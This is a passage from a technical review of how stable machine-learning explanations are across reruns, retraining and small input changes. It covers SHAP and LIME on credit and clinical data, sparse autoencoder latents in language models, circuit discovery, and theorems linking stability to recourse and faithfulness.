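Hwang and colleagues also found that, on the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, while the reverse was true on the two large ones. A lender with plenty of data may therefore gain more from computing SHAP with more background records than from making its training more stable.

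Some ways of reducing the variation change the explanation itself. K-Means, a common shortcut, groups similar background records and replaces each group with a single representative, which made SHAP much more consistent between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the resulting top-three lists differed from the list SHAP produced with all the training records as background. With randomly chosen background records, 6 percent did. Hwang and colleagues point out that K-Means changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so the difference isn't simply an estimation error.

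### Stable at the top or stable overall

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) found that two measures of stability could rank the same models in opposite orders. They used records of 5,964 shipments of medical supplies to train six models to predict whether a shipment would travel by air or by land and sea. The models were logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and another tree ensemble. For each of 20 random splits of the data, they retrained the models and ranked 47 features by their average absolute SHAP values over 100 shipments.

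Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable model. Its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.92 across the 190 pairs of runs, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But for the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most stable, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76, while a small neural network had an average of 0.38. Random top-five lists from 47 features would average about 0.06, so even the neural network's lists overlapped much more than they would by chance.

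The tree ensembles scored worse on the full ranking because most of the 47 features had almost no importance, and tiny changes were enough to reorder them. The data preparation contributed to this by turning six variables into 47 features, with a separate yes-or-no feature for each of the 38 destination countries and five product groups. If Balfaqih and Arief had given destination and product group a single score each, as Hwang and colleagues did with their categorical variables, there would have been no long list of minor features to reorder.

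The top-five result is more relevant to a logistics manager who acts on the leading features. But it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because each run also used different background records and explained shipments from a different test set.

The same two measures also gave different results when Balfaqih and Arief compared different models. Correlations between the models' average feature rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, because most features had little importance in every model. The average Jaccard similarity of their top five features was only 0.44, which corresponds to sharing about three of the five.

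### How far down a ranking holds

An average similarity score doesn't show which positions in a ranking are secure. Conti and colleagues address this with a measure of separability. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same model and input and record the distribution of each feature's scores. For two features with score distributions $p$ and $q$, they calculate

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(s),q(s))\,ds}{\int \max(p(s),q(s))\,ds}.$$

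The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ features has a separation of at least 0.9.

If the scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that are $\Delta$ apart, the formula becomes

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

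where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A separation of 0.9 then requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the two scores also vary independently, a single run would put the features in the opposite order about 3 percent of the time.

Suppose payment history has an average score of 0.30, savings 0.20 and income 0.19, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The explanation is 2-stable because $k$-stability compares only features within the top $k$, and the top two, payment history and savings, are 5 standard deviations apart. But savings and income are only half a standard deviation apart, so income would overtake savings in more than a third of runs. Conti and colleagues offer another version that compares every feature in a chosen group with every feature outside it. By that test, payment history alone would be a secure group,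 but payment history and savings together would not.

One study tested LIME, SHAP and DiCE on 50 cases from each of four datasets, using an explainer that gave random scores as a baseline. DiCE scores features by looking for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. SHAP was generally the most stable and DiCE the least, sometimes close to the random baseline. On two of the datasets, including one on diabetes, SHAP gave practically identical scores in every run.

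Both studies measured rerun stability, but Hwang and colleagues found much less of it in SHAP, probably because they drew new background records for every run, while Conti and colleagues seem to have kept the same ones. When Hwang and colleagues used all the training records as background for their diabetes data, which left nothing to draw at random, the share of pairs above the threshold also rounded to zero.

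Conti and colleagues acknowledge that separability, like other measures of stability, cannot detect consistent errors. A method that describes the model correctly could also score poorly if two features are almost equally important. In simulations with known importances, explanations became less $k$-stable as the researchers moved those importances closer together.

### What a claim of stability should include

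A claim of stability should state what the analysts varied, by how much, and what they kept fixed. On Give Me Some Credit, the top-three list for FT-Transformer changed in 49 percent of comparisons when Hwang and colleagues used 100 background records and in 19 percent when they used 1,600, so a lender could quote either figure for the same model. The claim should also name the explanation method, since Elangovan and Ting found that changing the method changed which of three chest X-ray models had the most stable explanations (*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, 2026).

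Analysts should also say which measure they used, how many features it covered, and why. For FT-Transformer on the smaller credit dataset, the top-two list changed in 14 percent of comparisons and the top-five list in 46 percent, averaged over four ways of choosing background records. A lender that gives applicants four reasons should therefore test the stability of the top four features. The number of runs also affects the result. Conti and colleagues found that, on one of their datasets, features looked better separated with five runs than with 50.

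The result needs a baseline and some indication of how much it varies between cases, because an average over all applicants may not apply to any one of them. For individual cases, Hwang and colleagues suggest a report like the following, which covers five runs for Alice, whose loan application FT-Transformer rejected.

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
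| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

For illustration, the researchers call a feature stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs. None of Alice's features meets this threshold, even though the model estimated a 94 percent probability that she was a bad credit risk. The median applicant in the same dataset has three stable features. Alice's explanation is unusually unstable, and a lender that looked only at the typical applicant would miss her case.

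## How much explanations change in practice

Gan and colleagues measured how much explanations change when an analyst works from a slightly different sample of the same data. They studied four tasks on tabular data. For classification, which predicts a category, and regression, which predicts a number, the explanation was a ranking of features. For clustering, which sorts records into groups, the explanation was the groups themselves. For dimension reduction, which compresses many features into a few so that people can plot the records, it was the plot.

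The researchers ran each feature importance method 100 times on each dataset and each of the other methods 50 times, for a total of more than 250,000 runs. They wanted to know whether a method gives similar explanations when the sample changes, whether different methods agree, and whether more accurate models have more stable explanations.

### Changing the training sample

Gan and colleagues used 13 datasets each for classification and regression, and scored stability by the average overlap between lists of the top ten features, where 1 means the lists are identical. The scores were generally low and varied widely between datasets. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights scored 0.81 on PANCAN, which has 761 tumour samples with 13,244 gene measurements each. The same method scored 0.22 on DNase, a DNA sequencing dataset that also has more features than records.

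The gap between methods was widest on DNase, where permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9 and every other method scored below 0.3. An analyst who used only that method would have concluded that the explanation was reliable, but the high score could have a trivial cause. When a dataset has very many features, shuffling any one of them may leave a forest's accuracy unchanged. If most features tie at zero importance and the software lists ties in column order, the same features could fill the top ten in every run without mattering to the model.

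Random forests, with either their built-in scores or permutation importance, gave the most stable feature rankings on average. Shapley values and the methods for neural networks gave the least stable. No method was the most stable on every dataset, so an analyst cannot rely on published comparisons instead of testing stability.

Simpler models didn't always produce more stable rankings. Linear models and decision trees usually had more stable rankings than neural networks, but permutation importance with a random forest, a much more complex model, was often more stable than both of the simple models.

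The results may understate how well neural networks can do, because Gan and colleagues trained them for only two passes through the data for classification and ten for regression. The networks were fairly accurate on most datasets, but longer training might have changed their explanations.

Comparing scores across datasets is also difficult because the number of features differs. For two random rankings of $n$ features, the expected average overlap of the top $k$ is

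$$\frac{k+1}{2n}.$$

With $k = 10$, the baseline is 0.42 for a wine dataset with 13 features and less than 0.001 for PANCAN. Explanations were more stable in regression than in classification, but this may partly reflect a higher baseline. Gan and colleagues mention four regression datasets on which linear and tree-based models did especially well, and three of them have 13 features or fewer.

### Agreement between methods

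To compare methods, the researchers gave them the same training sample and measured the overlap between their rankings. In classification, the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.3 for most pairs of methods. Tree-based methods overlapped with one another somewhat more, at about 0.4.

The models' predictions agreed much more than their explanations. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which also gives each feature a fixed weight, made the same prediction for 92 percent of test cases, but their feature rankings had an average overlap of 0.34.

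Much of this disagreement is between explanations of different models, so both rankings may be faithful. Comparing explanation methods on the same model is a fairer test. Gan and colleagues compared Shapley values with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The two methods had an overlap of 0.6 on the same type of neural network.

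### Accuracy as a guide to stability

Gan and colleagues plotted explanation stability against accuracy and found no dependable relationship, although earlier research, including Liu and Udell's, had suggested that accurate models have more stable explanations. A lender therefore cannot reliably infer stability from accuracy, which is easy to measure. Within a single dataset, more accurate methods did not generally have more stable rankings. The link was statistically significant in only two classification datasets and two regression datasets. One of the four was a genetics dataset on which the neural networks predicted poorly and had unstable rankings, which was enough to produce the link.

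For any given method, higher accuracy on a dataset did not reliably come with higher stability, and none of the trends across datasets was significant. On the wine data, for example, accuracy was only about 0.5, but the stability of most rankings was about 0.9.

These results show that accuracy is a poor substitute for a stability test, but the two may still be related. Most methods had similar accuracy on any one dataset, which made a trend hard to detect, and each comparison across datasets had at most 13 points. In regression, the fitted trend was positive for every method, which is consistent with a weak relationship, but these trends aren't independent evidence because the methods shared the same datasets.

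In classification, accurate models tended to give each person the same prediction after retraining, but the models' feature rankings were usually inconsistent.

### Stable groups that match nothing

In clustering, an algorithm sorts records into groups without seeing correct labels. Researchers use it, for example, to look for unknown subtypes of a disease. Gan and colleagues chose datasets with known categories, so they could check both whether the groups stayed the same and whether they matched those categories. They measured both with the adjusted Rand index, which equals 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance.

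Clusters were more stable than feature rankings, and their stability was often higher than their accuracy. On measurements of 236 bees from nine species, one algorithm produced almost the same groups every time, with a stability of 0.993, but the groups' agreement with the actual species was only 0.472.

The clearest case was TCGA, a set of records from 445 breast cancer patients in five known classes. The researchers compressed the data with each of their dimension reduction methods and then clustered the result. The groups were moderately stable, but every method scored zero for accuracy, meaning the groups matched the known classes no better than chance. They could reflect another difference between the patients, such as where a hospital processed the samples, but a doctor who took them for the five classes would make similar mistakes on every run.

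This happened even though the algorithms benefited from information that a scientist looking for new subtypes would lack. Gan and colleagues set each algorithm to find the correct number of groups, and for some algorithms they also used the known categories to choose the best measure of distance between records.

One of the dimension reduction methods was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It was the most consistent of the methods in which records it placed close together, but the least consistent in which clusters they formed. Whether its plots count as stable therefore depends on whether the reader uses them to find similar records or to identify clusters.

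The study does not cover images, text, rule-based explanations or LIME. Its results concern only global explanations, because it adds up local scores over the whole training set before ranking the features.

### Blood pressure at the top and bottom of a ranking

*Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) gives a medical example of low stability. It uses records of 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Matijevic and Yau trained neural networks on bootstrap samples to predict coronary heart disease from sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure (the pressure during and between heartbeats).

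The SHAP rankings of the features differed widely between networks. In one network, the two blood pressure readings were the two most important features. In others they ranked much lower, and in some they came last. There were only six features, so small differences among dozens of unimportant ones cannot explain this. Depending on which network's ranking a doctor saw, they could conclude that the model relied mainly on blood pressure or that it hardly used it. The two readings tend to rise and fall together, which makes it easier for a network to rely on one of them or on neither.

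The predictions were unstable too. When Matijevic and Yau trained a network on the original data in the usual way, its risk estimates differed from the bootstrapped networks' median estimate by an average of 8.8 percentage points. This may explain part of the instability in the explanations, because SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and at least some of the SHAP values have to change when the predicted risk does.

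Averaging the predictions of many networks is the standard remedy and gave the most stable predictions here. Matijevic and Yau object that the average has no single explanation, because its member networks use the features differently. They instead trained one network with a penalty for predictions far from those of the bootstrapped networks. On the Framingham data, this cut the average difference from 8.8 to 5.7 percentage points with no substantial loss of accuracy. On records of about 41,000 heart attack patients, it fell from 5.9 to 1.9 points.

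A single network gives the doctor one ranking, which may still be unstable. Matijevic and Yau compared the new network's SHAP values with those of an ordinary network and found a strong correlation on two of their three clinical datasets and a moderate one (0.53) on the third. Testing whether the penalty stabilises explanations would require training the penalised network repeatedly on new samples and comparing the rankings.

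### What makes explanations change after retraining

Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, identified three causes of this instability in neural networks: how much the data change, how strongly training penalises large weights, and how sharply the model's output curves.

The penalty on large weights is called weight decay. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared parameters, so a larger $\gamma$ pulls all the parameters towards zero. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters before the data change and $\theta_2$ the parameters afterwards. To measure the change in the data, $d$, the researchers pair each old record with a new one so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Apart from a small constant,

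$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the model's error can change when its input changes.

If the model fits both datasets almost perfectly, the old parameters have almost no error on the old data, so their error on the new data is at most $Ld$. The new parameters minimize the total loss on the new data, and the weight decay penalty ensures that moving a distance $r$ away from them raises that loss by at least $\gamma r^2$. The distance between the old and new parameters therefore satisfies $\gamma r^2 \le Ld$, or $r \le \sqrt{Ld/\gamma}$. Quadrupling the weight decay halves this bound, and quadrupling the change in the data doubles it.

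Meyer and colleagues prove that the average change in a model's gradients, which saliency maps display, is at most a certain factor times the change in its parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, this factor grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, so it has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus is similar but has a rounded corner.

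The proofs assume a simple loss function with a single minimum, which real networks don't have, so the researchers tested the predictions on larger networks. In one test, they trained a network on World Health Organization data from before 2012 to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median. They then retrained it from scratch on the full dataset. Without weight decay, the gradients changed by an average of 0.295. With weight decay of 0.001 the change was 0.150, and with 0.01 it was 0.003.

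The last figure probably overstates the benefit. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which tends to shrink the gradients, so the changes would get smaller even if features swapped places in the ranking as often as before. Rankings don't have this problem, and stronger weight decay also made the top five features more stable on credit data. Curvature had a smaller effect. Replacing ReLU with a softplus function reduced the average change in gradients from 0.150 to 0.102, and a smoother softplus reduced it to 0.076.

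The explanation method mattered at least as much as the training. Meyer and colleagues added a little random noise to the training records in the credit data, which had 9,871 loan applicants and 23 features. They retrained the network from the same starting values and compared each applicant's top five features before and after.

| Explanation method | Average share of the top five that stayed in it with the same sign | Applicants whose whole top five stayed the same, signs included |
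|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 55% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% |
| SHAP | 70% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many slightly altered copies of the input. This smooths out sudden changes in the gradient, including those that are part of the model, so SmoothGrad's high stability score is not evidence that it describes the model better.

The unstable methods' explanations changed in different ways. With SHAP, most of the change came from features entering or leaving the top five, since 79 percent of applicants had no top-five feature that changed direction between the two networks. With LIME, only 16 percent had no such feature.

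Meyer and colleagues also found that explanations changed more when training used a higher learning rate (larger steps), smaller batches of records or more passes through the data. They advise developers to use the smoothest activation function available and as much weight decay as accuracy allows, and to update the existing network with new data where possible instead of retraining from scratch. Their results support updating less clearly than the other recommendations. In the life expectancy test, updating changed the gradients less than retraining at the two lower levels of weight decay, but more at the highest. The two procedures also used different amounts of training.

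### Features inside language models

Input features do little to explain a large language model, because its input is just text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to explain such models by working out what their internal parts do, but stability is a problem for these explanations too.

As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that translates the activations into a form that people can read. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

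$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat h$ close to $h$, while the function $\sigma$ helps keep most of $z$ at zero. In the TopK design, for example, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $z$, called a latent, ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. Many papers call latents "features", but the autoencoder learns latents, unlike features such as income, which a lender chooses to record.

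Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders that differ only in their random seed find the same latents. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because latents come in no particular order, the researchers paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two latents' weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

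Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and compared the features, or latents, that they learned. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia shared only 42 percent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 percent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

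Many of the latents without a counterpart were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted well where it was active. The most similar latent in the other autoencoder responded to groups of characters inside longer words. Some researchers hope to list everything a model represents so they can verify, for instance, that it will never lie. If one training run misses many meaningful latents, failing to find one for deception is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

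Earlier studies had reported more stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, previous work on GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared, but with smaller autoencoders and a ReLU design instead of TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, ReLU designs were also more stable, and adding latents reduced the overlap.

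Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much greater consistency is possible and that researchers should make it a priority. They paired the latents of two autoencoders in a similar way and averaged the similarity over the pairs. With a TopK design and suitable training, the average reached about 0.80 on the activations of a language model.

That figure is easier to reconcile with those of Paulo and Belrose than it looks, because the average similarity can be 0.80 even when fewer than 80 percent of latents are shared. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold.

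Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect autoencoders to agree. If the activations are combinations of at most $k$ underlying directions, and two autoencoders rebuild them perfectly with $k$ latents at a time, then under certain conditions both must find the same directions. In a simulation with 16 known directions, TopK autoencoders recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. But the researchers had set the number of latents and $k$ to the correct values. Nobody knows the correct values for a language model, or whether there are any, and real autoencoders never rebuild the activations perfectly.

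### Different latents for the same region

Retraining an autoencoder with a different seed tests rerun stability, because the language model stays the same. Two runs can produce conflicting lists of latents without either being wrong, because there may be more than one correct list. For example, any position on a floor can be described by its distances north and east of a corner or by its distances along two diagonals.

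In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this accounts for some of the instability. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and varied only the starting weights. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. About 52 percent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the others, and about 10 percent reappeared in no more than 5 percent. On average, a latent reappeared in 75 percent of the others. This is much higher than the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used a looser matching rule and smaller autoencoders.

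Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated how this could happen by generating artificial activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that the simulation doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real models have the same cause.

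The unstable latents also had less effect on the language model. They were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. Removing stable latents worsened the autoencoder's reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know what the model does most of the time, but less so for a safety auditor looking for rare behaviour, since a latent with little average effect can still matter in the few cases where it is active.

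More training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8 percent remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. The ReLU design almost eliminated unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. It captured 83 percent of their variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK with about the same number of active latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most of the stable latents disappeared, which exposed a failure that the usual check of interpretability could miss, because automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well. A plausible description therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

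### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. To find one, they measure how much each connection between the network's components contributes. Suppose that a model reads "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The researchers run the model on this sentence, $x$, and on an altered version, $x'$, that calls for a different answer. They then run it on $x$ again, but give one connection $e$ the value that it had for $x'$. Its importance is the resulting change in the output,

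$$S(e,x,x') = Y\bigl(x, M_e(x')\bigr) - Y\bigl(x, M_e(x)\bigr),$$

where $M_e$ is the value of the connection and $Y$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. The researchers average this score over many sentences and keep the most important connections.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how stable circuits are. They used three small language models (GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B) and three standard tasks: choosing a later year, matching a verb to its subject, and working out who receives something in a short story. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the sentences, repeated the circuit search on each, and measured the Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets of connections. In other tests, they reworded the sentences, altered them in different ways, or changed the search settings.

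Almost every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. The instability began with the connections' scores, which varied widely from sentence to sentence even when the researchers computed them exactly for GPT-2. Exact scores take too long to compute for every connection in a larger model, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients, which added more variation. Selecting connections by a cutoff can then turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits, since a connection just above the cutoff in one sample may fall just below it in the next.

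Variation between sentences isn't necessarily an error, because a connection may matter for one sentence and not for another. But a circuit is supposed to describe the model's behaviour on a whole task, and a connection's average importance over all the sentences in that task is a fixed number. If the circuit changes from one bootstrap sample to the next, the sample was too small to establish which connections belong in the circuit, even if every score was exact. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat the search on resampled data and publish the circuit's stability along with the circuit.

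## Correct explanations that change with small changes in the input

Input stability requires nearly identical cases to get nearly identical explanations. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) describe a simple model for which a correct explanation has to break this rule. The model is a decision tree whose first split sends a case down one branch if a certain feature is below 3 and down another if it is above 3. Cases with values of 2.99 and 3.01 take different branches, and the tree may then use completely different features to decide them.

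Suppose the feature is the number of years an applicant has held her job, so that 2.99 and 3.01 are about a week apart. The tree uses savings below three years and payment history above three years. A faithful explanation might give savings a score of 0.6 and payment history a score of 0 at 2.99, and scores of 0 and 0.8 at 3.01. The distance between these explanations is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1$. The local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, is therefore $1/0.02 = 50$. At 2.999 and 3.001 it would be 500, and it has no upper limit as the inputs approach the threshold. Both explanations are correct, so the high ratio does not indicate an error in either.

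If both applicants got the same scores, the ratio would fall to zero, but at least one explanation would be wrong. Giving both applicants scores of 0.3 and 0.4, halfway between the correct ones, would put each explanation off by 0.5. No other shared explanation has a smaller total error, because by the triangle inequality the two errors add up to at least 1, the distance between the correct explanations.

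This refutes the claim that every correct explanation has input stability, but it doesn't show that instability is normal. An applicant with 2.5 years in her job could gain or lose a month without crossing the threshold, and her explanation should stay the same unless another split lies nearby.

### When stable advice cannot help everyone

Smooth models can also cause trouble when people use explanations for recourse, which means finding changes they can make to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, illustrate this with a website that checks profile photos. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the background and the person, and accepts the photo if the result is large enough, so the background can be either much lighter or much darker than the person.

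Let $x$ be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the site accepts a difference of at least 30 in either direction, and a user can change $x$ by up to 40. At $x=-20$, she has to make the background darker, because making it lighter would bring $x$ to 20 at most. At $x=20$, she has to make it lighter. Between −10 and 10, either change would work.

Now suppose the explanation is a single number, negative for "darker" and positive for "lighter". To be useful, it has to be negative at −20 and positive at 20. If it changes continuously (without jumps), it must pass through zero between −10 and 10. A user at that point gets no advice, even though she could succeed by going either darker or lighter.

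The general result covers any number of features. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs that a user can reach from $x$ and that would satisfy her. Fokkema and colleagues call an explanation $\varphi(x)$ recourse sensitive if it points towards at least one of these inputs whenever there are any:

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y-x) \quad\text{for some } \alpha>0 \text{ and } y\in T(x).$$

The result assumes that users can move only a limited distance and that a user's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the move. For at least one starting output, she must be unsatisfied if she stays where she is but satisfied if she reaches some other output. The possible inputs must also include a line, longer than the distance she can move, along which she can move freely. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method is both continuous and recourse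 sensitive. The proof constructs a function along that line that forces the advice to reverse, as in the photo example.

The theorem guarantees only that such a model exists, but Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, including neural networks, decision trees and even linear models with one squared feature. It arises wherever some users have to move one way, others the opposite way, and those in between can move either way.

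Simple linear models avoid this problem, as does any continuous classifier whose accepted inputs form a convex set, provided that users face no limits other than distance. In a convex set, every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted, so each user has a single nearest accepted input, and the direction towards it changes gradually. The photo checker's accepted inputs don't form a convex set because it accepts very light and very dark backgrounds but rejects those in between.

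The theorem shows a conflict between stability and usefulness, not between stability and correctness. The gradient of the photo model is $2x$, which changes smoothly and is correct everywhere. It is zero at $x=0$ because a tiny change in brightness has almost no effect there. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at altered copies of the input, also gives $2x$, however large the alterations are. Both explanations are stable and faithful, but neither helps a user at $x=0$ who could get her photo accepted by making a larger change.

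Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on actual photos. For one rejected photo, SHAP, the gradient methods and two versions of LIME each gave every pixel the same score. None of these explanations indicated a change that would help, although a dark enough background would have got the photo accepted.

When recourse and stability conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first. They also suggest giving users several options instead of one. Users at −1 and 1 could then both learn that they can make the background lighter or darker, whereas they would get opposite advice if they were given only the direction to the nearest accepted photo. The list of options still has to change somewhere, because a lighter background stops being an option below −10.

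### Faithfulness where the output jumps

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, consider stability necessary for a useful explanation and propose a score to measure it. Yet they also prove that, under their definition of faithfulness, no faithful explanation can be stable at a point where the model's output jumps. They call an explanation $E$ locally faithful to a model $f$ at $x$ if there is a constant $c>0$ such that

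$$d\bigl(E(x),E(x')\bigr) \ge c\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|$$

for every $x'$ close to $x$, where $d$ is the distance between explanations. This rules out an explanation that never changes, whatever the model does.

If the output jumps at $x$, there are inputs arbitrarily close to $x$ whose outputs differ from $f(x)$ by at least some fixed positive amount $\eta$. By the definition, their explanations must differ from $E(x)$ by at least $c\eta$. Stability would require that difference to shrink to zero as the inputs approach $x$, so the explanation is unstable at $x$. With $c=0.5$ and a jump of 0.4, for example, the explanations of these inputs differ from $E(x)$ by at least 0.2.

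The definition is too strict, however, because it requires the explanation to change whenever the output does. In a linear model, the output changes with the input but the weights stay the same. The weights therefore fail this test of faithfulness, even though they explain the model completely and Sengupta and colleagues themselves use them as an example of perfect stability.

The output can also jump without a change in the reasons for it. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $30,000 and accepts everyone else. The output jumps at the threshold, but income is the only reason on both sides, so an explanation that names the deciding feature can be both faithful and stable. In the job tenure example, by contrast, the tree switches from one feature to another, and it could do so even if both applicants had the same predicted risk.

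The theorem is therefore most relevant to explanations whose scores must reflect the size of the model's output. SHAP values are one example, because they must add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output.

### SHAP values and the smoothness of the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use this property to show that SHAP values can be stable only where the model is. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$, then

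$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1(x)+\dots+\phi_d(x).$$

Suppose that each value $\phi_j$ changes by no more than $\varepsilon_j$ within some region around a patient. The average output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ is the same for everyone, so

$$|f(x)-f(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d$$

for every $x$ in the region, where $x_0$ is the patient's own record. With five features and a limit of 0.02 on each, the predicted risk can vary by at most 0.10. Conversely, if a similar patient's risk is 0.60 instead of 0.20, at least one SHAP value must differ by 0.08 or more. No improvement in the software can remove that difference without making the values add up to the wrong total.

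This limits the stability of SHAP values but not of rankings. When an applicant crosses the lender's income threshold, the SHAP value of income changes from negative to positive, but income still ranks first.

A steady output doesn't guarantee steady SHAP values either. If the SHAP value for payment history falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the value for savings rises from 0.1 to 0.3, their total stays the same. Günther and colleagues describe a heart disease model in which age had a positive SHAP value for some of a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and a negative one for others, even when their ages were almost the same. The example doesn't show how much of this variation came from changes in the predicted risk and how much from changes in the way SHAP divided it among the features.

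Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a result in the other direction, that a smooth enough model must have stable SHAP values. Suppose that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. This must also hold for the artificial inputs that SHAP creates when it treats features as absent. Each SHAP value averages differences between two outputs. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each output by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, so it changes their difference by at most twice that. Each of the $d$ SHAP values can therefore change by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$, and the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is at most

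$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With nine features and $L=0.5$, the explanations of two applicants who are 0.02 apart can differ by at most 0.06. The tree has no such limit because its output can jump at a threshold.

The smallest value of $L$ that works for every pair of inputs is hard to calculate for a neural network, and one region where the output changes quickly can make it very large. Khan and colleagues therefore use the share of nearby pairs for which the output changes slowly. When they trained smoother models on simulated and real data, SHAP and other methods that score features by removing them gave similar explanations for nearby inputs more often.

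### Smoothing and its cost

A developer can make explanations more stable by smoothing either the model, as Khan and colleagues did, or only the explanation.

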